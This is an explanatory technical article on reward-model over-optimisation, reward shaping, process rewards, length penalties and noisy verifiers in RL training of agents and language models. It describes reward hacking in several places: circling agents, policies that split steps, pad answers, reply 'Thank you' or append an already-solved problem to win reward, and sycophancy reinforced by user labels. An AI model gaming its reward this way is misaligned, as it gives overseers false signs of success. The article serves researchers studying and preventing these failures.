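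Labeling the policy's new answers fills a gap in the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week, adding comparisons of the latest policies' answers. To test whether newer data helps even when there isn't more of it, they trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only original comparisons, while the other used about one-third original comparisons and took the rest from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the newer mixture.

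Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated labelling. Suppose training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round has the same constants, the gains add up to

$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gain at *d* = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. Under the formula, the best possible gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is too optimistic. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

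### Which explanation fits a particular run?

The simulations show that a reward model can cause over-optimisation even when every label is correct. Ordinary overfitting to the labelled pairs does not fully explain this, because reward models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs scored the answers that optimisation selected differently. A developer therefore cannot rule out over-optimisation by testing a reward model on held-out pairs alone.

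Simulations leave out human labelling errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and that their experiments cannot measure this. Users in the trial of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update preferred the new version, so new labels from them could have reinforced the sycophancy.

The question labellers are asked can also cause the problem. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data seldom included an excellent reply. Some early policies then recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not have helped much, and Bai and colleagues proposed asking workers for the best reply instead.

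A developer can measure both causes on the same answers. In an invented example, the trained policy and the starting model each answer 200 new prompts. The reward model scores the trained policy's answer higher on 85 per cent of them, the usual labellers prefer it on 60 per cent, and experts with more time prefer it on 45 per cent. The 25-point gap between the reward model and the labellers is the reward model's error on new answers, and the remedy is fresh labels. The other 15 points, between the labellers and the experts, come from the labels themselves, so the developer needs better judgements. With 200 prompts, each human percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so differences of this size are unlikely to be chance.

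## When the reward is shaped with extra terms

Developers can also create a reward gap themselves. Even when they know the exact result of an episode, they often add other terms to the reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. The agent then trains on the sum, which is only a proxy for the result.

Designers add extra terms because a reward that arrives only at the end is slow to learn from. Suppose a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and earns a reward only if all ten are right. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in a million episodes, and until then it gets no information about which choices were good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) contrasts sparse rewards like this one with shaped rewards, which increase as the agent gets closer to the goal.

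Designers may reward progress, such as distance covered towards a target, or subgoals, such as lifting a block before stacking it. They may also reward style, such as smooth movement or a short answer. Irpan describes a robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face, as a first step towards stacking it. The policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block.

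### When circling pays better than arriving

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a paper of the same name, gives a small example. An agent moves along four squares in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth. It loses 1 point for each move between squares and gets 100 for the move into the goal. Walking straight from the first square to the goal therefore earns it 100 − 3 = 97 points.

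To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move to the right between squares but subtracts nothing extra for a move to the left. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left loses 1, so stepping right and back earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat this for ever. With a limit of 1,000 moves, the best plan is to step back and forth for 996 moves and then walk to the goal. That earns 604 points, compared with 106 for walking straight there. Without the bonus, the same plan would earn −899.

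Discounting can hide the fault. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 51 points and walking straight about 103, so the bonus does no harm. With a factor of 0.999, circling is worth about 500 and walking straight about 106. Changing only the discount factor could therefore make a harmless bonus harmful.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

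A boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) also went in circles. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players. The points were part of the original game, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

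### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

The circling agents earned reward for progress and kept it when they retreated. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the extra reward

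$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount. Over an episode that visits states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>T</sub>, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each state in between enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the total extra reward is the same whatever it does.

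In the row of squares, let the potentials be −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 for any state where an episode ends. With no discounting, a move right still earns 2 points, but a move left now loses 4, so stepping right and back loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

| Behaviour, with a limit of 1,000 moves | Original reward | With 3 points per move right | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
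| Go back and forth for 996 moves, then finish | −899 | 604 | −890 |
| Go back and forth throughout | −1,000 | 500 | −991 |

The potentials raise every return by 9 and leave their order alone.

The proof uses the same cancellation for single actions. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the best expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

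Now subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(*s*′) inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward *R* + *F*, so the best values under that reward are *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

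Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without knowing more about the task, a designer cannot be sure that an added term of any other form will leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot reward circling, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. If a milestone worth 20 points lies five moves off the shortest path, and each move subtracts 1 point, the detour there and back loses 10 points and gains 20.

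### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns the best policy, and a real run stops long before the agent is guaranteed to have found it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The potentials therefore act as a first guess at the values. In a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, a good guess for a square eight moves from the goal is −8/0.8, or −10. In a maze, a guess based on straight-line distance could lead the agent into a dead end beside the exit, and a short run might end before the agent corrects the guess.

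Even adding the same constant to every potential can affect learning. With a discount of 0.99, adding 100 lowers the extra reward by 1 on every step before the last. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a shift can make shaping more effective, depending on the initial value estimates and the task's own rewards.

The guarantee also has conditions that are easy to break in code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, every state that can end the episode needs a potential of zero. Suppose a bicycle falls over close to the goal and the designer has left a high potential on that state. The agent keeps the reward for getting close, so a reckless ride that ends in a fall may earn more reward than a careful one.

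Potentials that change during training also need care. The same paper relies on a 2012 extension of the theorem that allows potentials to vary over time, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. The sum still telescopes if each state has the same potential when the agent enters and leaves it, but not if the potentials are recalculated in between.

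### Step-by-step rewards for reasoning

A language model that solves maths problems often receives a sparse reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and writes 16 answers, all 16 will be wrong 85 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Developers therefore add a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Because this reward is learned, it has the weaknesses of any reward model, and adding up its scores creates another problem.

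In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. When the model's return was the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five maths tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. Also scoring the final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. In one example, planning steps scored higher than the steps that carried out the plan, so the updates favoured planning without solving.

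Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with approximately the lowest step score. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, for a sum of 1.3. Five more planning steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 5.8 but leave the lowest score at −0.5. The table gives the average test scores for each base model with this rule.

| Base model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, with final-answer marks on 10% of problems |
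|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with step scores also needed only about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. The gain in final accuracy is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of the 5-point advantage over rewarding final answers alone comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems. Without AMC23, the average is 46.0 with step scores and 45.3 with final answers alone. The other two models keep an advantage of more than 3 points without it. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates them somewhat.

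When step scores were the whole reward, the lowest-score rule delayed the failure but did not prevent it. At update 270, the step-score reward rose while the share of correct final answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you" or nothing at all, and the process reward model gave these replies high scores because it judged each step without information about whether a solution would follow. Training stayed stable when the final answers to a tenth of the problems were also graded. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in such a run on Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed at update 365, after long, repetitive answers began to pass as correct.

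When the reward averages the step scores, a policy can exploit it in a different way, by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards built from a model that judges both the steps and the whole solution. One gave 40 per cent of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60 per cent to the overall verdict. If a solution has one correct step and one wrong one, the steps contribute 0.2 to the reward. Splitting the correct step into nine raises this to 0.36, though the solution is still wrong. The policy learned to split simple operations, and its training reward rose steadily, but its test accuracy was the lowest of the four.

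Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and without a further penalty the policy put its whole solution into a single step. The best reward reinforced only the correct steps of solutions that did better than average and discouraged only the wrong steps of those that did worse. The policy trained with it averaged 44.0 per cent on three tests, compared with 41.1 per cent using the overall verdict alone, though this reward also needed a penalty on the number of steps.

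Rewarding the differences between adjacent step scores stops a model from accumulating reward by padding its answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) does this, so the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. An overrated step can still receive too much reward, but only once. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, also writes its step signal as a difference in potential. Its training method then rescales rewards within each group of answers, so the paper presents the theorem as support for the design rather than as a guarantee.

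### Penalties on length and format

Reasoning models often write far more than they need to, so developers add a length penalty to the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a correct answer of *L* tokens (pieces of words) gets a reward of 1 − *cL* and a wrong one gets 0. According to the paper, simply combining the correctness and length terms often lowers performance.

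For example, suppose *c* is 0.0001. A model that writes 4,000 tokens and is right 95 per cent of the time averages 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A model that writes 500 tokens and is right 85 per cent of the time averages 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, so training favours the less accurate model. If *c* is ten times smaller, the averages are 0.91 and 0.85, and training favours the more accurate model. *SHAPE* (2026) knowingly gives up the theorem's guarantee to make reasoning shorter, and instead proves that every correct solution earns more than any incorrect one. Correct answers also earn more than wrong ones in the calculation above, so this property alone does not protect accuracy.

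Studies disagree about whether shortening answers must reduce accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. *DLER* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, simply cut answers off at a length limit and attributed the usual loss of accuracy to poor training settings. With better settings, it reports answers over 70 per cent shorter and accuracy above all earlier baselines. Both findings can be right if most answers contain padding that a model can drop before it starts dropping steps it needs.

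Rewarding length also causes problems. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model rewarded for longer reasoning about charts repeated identical steps, and training could collapse permanently. Giving partial rewards as the reasoning passed set lengths fixed this. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three rewards. With only the final-answer reward, answer length fell almost to zero. Adding a reward for reasoning quality made it grow without limit, and then adding a length penalty kept it stable. An extra term can therefore correct a fault in the original training, but it may need another term to limit its effect.

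Format rules can close loopholes if following them is a condition for any reward rather than a way to earn a bonus. Rahman and colleagues gave no reward unless a solution had exactly one marked answer and no text after it. Without this condition, the policy added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the reward model scored that one instead. The training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while test accuracy was close to zero.

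### Log the unshaped reward

A developer should record the unshaped reward in every episode, even if the agent never trains on it. If the shaped return keeps rising while the unshaped reward stalls or falls, that is a sign of trouble. This happens on the training levels too, so a developer doesn't need held-out levels to detect it. Cheng and colleagues could place the failure at update 270 because they logged the final-answer marks in runs that did not train on them. Plotting each added term separately, along with the number of steps and the length of answers, shows which term the agent is exploiting.

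If both curves stall, the agent may be stuck. Irpan considers this much more common than gaming the reward. He describes a simulated two-legged robot that should have learned to run but flipped onto its back and slid along, probably because it first earned reward by falling forward. An agent stuck like this needs to explore more, and removing a shaping term would not help.

Developers can also catch some faults before training by scoring a few hand-written behaviours, such as going straight to the goal, circling and stopping early. If circling scores highest, the reward needs changing. When a useful term cannot take the potential-based form, developers can shrink it to zero before training ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2022 method that does this, so the agent finishes training on the original reward. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking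 in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists a similar safeguard for length penalties, which switches the penalty off whenever accuracy drops.

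## When the reward is noisy

A developer who adds a shaping term knows how the training reward differs from the goal. Errors made by a verifier, a program or model that marks answers right or wrong, are harder to see. A verifier may reject a correct answer written in an unusual form, or pass a program that fails on cases its tests leave out. The developer should find out how often the reward is wrong, and whether it is wrong in the same way each time.

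### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Suppose a language model attempts the same maths problem 1,000 times and gives the correct answer, 12, in 300 of those attempts. If the verifier has a 10% chance of marking each attempt wrongly, about 270 of the 300 correct answers earn a reward of 1, and so do about 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The verifier's errors are random and independent across attempts, so with more attempts the average reward settles near 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the difference becomes clearer.

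Now suppose the verifier applies the answer key without error, but the key lists 21 instead of the correct answer, 12. The model always gets no reward for 12 and the full reward for 21, so more episodes only make it more likely to answer 21. Because the error is the same every time the level appears, the model can memorise it, as the agents did in the mazes with flipped rewards.

Most verifiers that are ordinary programs give the same text the same score every time, so their errors don't average out when the same answer is sampled repeatedly. The errors may still act like random noise if they are scattered over many different answers. Experiments that redraw the noise for each sampled answer therefore test a less harmful kind of error than a wrong answer key.

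### How error rates change the expected reward

A verifier's false positive rate, *f*<sub>+</sub>, is the share of wrong answers it passes. Its false negative rate, *f*<sub>−</sub>, is the share of right answers it rejects. Let *s* be the true success rate, the share of the model's answers that are right. Right answers pass with probability 1 − *f*<sub>−</sub> and wrong ones with probability *f*<sub>+</sub>, so the expected reward is

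$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = s\,(1 - f_-) + (1 - s)\,f_+ = f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,s$$

This is a straight line in *s*, and its slope is

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent, *J* is 0.7 and the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7*s*. A model that solves 40 per cent of problems averages 0.38, one that solves 80 per cent averages 0.66, and a perfect model averages 0.80. A reward curve that levels off at 0.8 could therefore belong to a model that already solves every problem. A developer who knows both rates can convert an average reward of 0.66 back to a success rate of (0.66 − 0.1)/0.7, or 80 per cent.

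The slope also measures how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. If it marks one right answer and one wrong answer, it passes only the right one 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and only the wrong one 2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.1). Otherwise it gives both the same mark. The first two figures differ by 70 percentage points, which is again *J*.

While *J* is positive, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest success rate. At *J* = 0, expected reward is the same at every success rate, so a verifier that passes 70 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones gives the model nothing to learn from. When *J* is negative, expected reward falls as the success rate rises. With 60 per cent false positives and 50 per cent false negatives, a model that gets everything wrong averages a reward of 0.6 and a perfect one averages 0.5, so training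 favours wrong answers.

Noise also makes it harder to compare checkpoints. With *J* = 0.7, a true difference of 10 points between two checkpoints shows up as 7. If pass rates are near the middle of the scale, detecting the difference takes about 1/*J*<sup>2</sup> times as many episodes as with a perfect reward, or about 2 times as many at *J* = 0.7 and 11 times at *J* = 0.3.

All of this assumes that the two rates are the same for every problem and every answer, so that a mark depends only on whether the answer is right.

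### When noise mainly slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether noise changes where training ends or only how fast it gets there. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that samples several answers to a problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes *f*<sub>+</sub>, which adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward. What remains, on average, is a gap of *J*/σ between right and wrong answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer and η sets the speed of learning, the simplest version of their model gives

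$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The sign of *J* alone decides the direction. When *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the reward. When it is negative, they take over. (If the model never solves a problem, *p* is 1 and stays there, even with a perfect verifier.)

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated each program's test result as the truth and randomly flipped some of these results, deciding independently for each answer. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs after 1,410 updates.

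| False positives | False negatives | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction in every row. At *J* = 0.7 the model improved 73 per cent as much as it did with correct rewards. The collapse in the last row is steep for such a small negative *J*. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and marks as zero. That would add false negatives and lower *J* further.

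The two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ by only about eight problems out of 594, but the formula predicts a difference in this direction. When 13 per cent of answers are right, σ is about 0.44 with false positives alone and 0.19 with false negatives alone, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. Most answers are wrong at this point, so a verifier that passes 70 per cent of the wrong ones passes many more wrong answers than right ones. Once most answers are right, the same formula predicts that false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

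The claim that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy remains a prediction, because the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy ones were still behind. Under the theory, training with a KL penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on *J*, so extra training would not make up for the noise.

### When wrong answers are fixed to problems

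Two months later, Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on a verifier's marks. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model trained on wrong answer keys came within 5 per cent of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had missed that two expressions were equal. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data set for these reasons, leaving 12,769 problems with keys that were actually wrong.

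They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on these keys. Compared with the same model trained on correct keys, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent.

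The wrong keys were answers the same model had produced earlier, so it could match them easily. Its average training reward was 149 per cent higher than with correct keys, and a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the run with wrong keys. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. Keys chosen at random did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

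Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 exercises from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original 600 scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected version. Both versions used the same questions, and the models were tested on a separately corrected set, so the comparison is good evidence of how much ordinary labelling mistakes reduce performance.

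### The type of noise explains most of the disagreement

*J* can be positive on average even when the reward favours wrong answers on some problems. Suppose half the keys in a data set are wrong, and on those problems one wrong answer in five matches the key. If the model gets equally many answers right in both halves, the overall false negative rate is 50 per cent, the false positive rate is 10 per cent and *J* is 0.4. The formula for random noise predicts slow but steady learning. But *J* is 1 on the problems with correct keys and −0.2 on the others, where the right answer is never rewarded. More training makes the model better on the first half and worse on the second, and the habits it learns on each half affect how it answers new problems.

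Gupta and Joshi (2026) reconcile the two results in much the same way in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. They conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Random mistakes mainly delay learning, while wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes steadily reduce accuracy. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger can make training collapse, even if they are rare at first.

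Some results do not fit a simple division into fixed and redrawn noise. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, so that all answers to an affected question got the opposite mark. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. The flips did less harm than wrong answer keys, possibly because a flip rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas a wrong key rewards only one, which the model may already favour. But in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping the rewards for 10 per cent of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping them for up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2. If redrawing the noise were all that mattered, the individual flips should have done less harm than the group flips.

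The model and the training settings also matter. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of its rewards, although *J* was still 0.4. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used random flips, a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Their method also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. A verifier therefore needs a positive *J*, but that does not guarantee that a particular run will succeed.

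### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the updates to allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction solves the straight-line equation for the true reward:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-}$$

With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, *J* is 0.7, so a pass counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejection as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The weakness of this correction is that it divides by *J*, so when *J* is 0.1 it multiplies random variation in the rewards by ten.

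The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each passed answer a weight of *f*<sub>−</sub> and each rejected answer a weight of *f*<sub>−</sub> − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. On average the update leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which moves the policy in the same direction as correct rewards would.

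Neither correction has any effect if GRPO then rescales the rewards. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same results for rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 as for rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore insert their corrected values after that step.

To estimate the false negative rate during training, the researchers have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a checker passes 400 answers and rejects 600. If the second model overturns 10 of 60 sampled rejections, about 100 of the 600 were mistakes. If all 400 passed answers were right, the checker rejected about 100 of 500 right answers, a false negative rate of about 20 per cent.

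The table shows average scores on six maths tests when Cai and colleagues used real verifiers. For the "rechecks" column, they rewarded answers that the verifier rejected but the second model accepted, and they did not correct the update.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with rechecks | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
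| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. Rescuing rejected answers without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models, possibly because the second model also rescued wrong answers. Using a language model as the only judge gave lower scores than the plain checker every time, and left the Llama model below its starting level.

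The corrections assume constant error rates, so Cai and colleagues also tested them with noise that depended on how an answer was written. The false negative rate was 5 per cent for some formats and 45 per cent for others, with 20 per cent false positives throughout. The smallest Qwen model averaged 20.3 before training, 17.6 after training without correction and 31.9 after training with the forward correction. In these results, uncorrected training made the model worse even though *J* was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35). Gupta and Joshi give slightly different figures for this test, 20.4 without correction and 31.2 with it, so it is unclear whether uncorrected training lowered the score, but the correction helped in both sets of figures.

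The forward correction doesn't reliably help when a problem's answer key is wrong in the same way every time. Zhu and Kang tested it with half the keys wrong and gave it the true noise rates, but it brought no consistent gain. Four other changes to GRPO did no better, and all five methods stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. On the uncorrected database exercises, models trained with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind models trained on the corrected ones. Reweighting passes and rejections can't help when the right answer to a problem never passes, so someone has to correct the key.

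### Why random rewards raised some scores

Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points using random rewards, compared with 29.1 points using correct rewards. A reward decided by a coin toss has *J* = 0, so it should teach a model nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

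Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the test problems had leaked into the data Qwen was trained on before reinforcement learning, a problem called contamination. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6 per cent, often to questions that the prompt did not include in full. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2 per cent correctly.

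So a high score can come from memory. To test whether random rewards also teach a skill, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. If Qwen's general strength in mathematics explained the earlier gains, random rewards should have helped here too.

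Part of the original gain also came from formatting. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when its prompts used the standard chat layout, which it had not learned to follow. Much of the apparent improvement disappeared when the comparison used the untrained model's score without that layout. Some improvement remained under random rewards, and contamination is one possible reason.

Contamination makes the MATH-500 result unreliable evidence of new skill, but it does not explain why random rewards change a model. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, an unlikely word can rise from 0.10 to at most about 0.12. A word at 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restrains its rise. Random updates may therefore strengthen habits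 the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. By Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping effect is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain, which suggests that the gains depend on the strength of the model.

A newer experiment supports the idea that random rewards can bring out existing abilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained a maths instruction followed by random text, with no problems to memorise. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Training on the same random text without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The paper reports a similar pattern in Qwen and Llama models. The instruction also specified how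 to lay out the final answer, so some of the gain may again come from formatting.

These explanations can all be partly true, and in each of them the model already had what it needed to solve the problems before this training began. A developer may therefore wrongly credit the reward for the gain. Developers can estimate how much of the gain would have appeared anyway by doing one control run with random rewards and another that rewards only the format. The final test should use problems written after the model's training data was collected.

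### How often real verifiers are wrong

Error rates differ widely between kinds of verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and passed no wrong ones, so *J* was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and passed 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so *J* was about 0.50. Small differences in settings also affect error rates. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of correct answers, which were written in different ways.

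Tests for computer programs can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Experts screened the problems before the set's release in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests enforced details that the problem did not require. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

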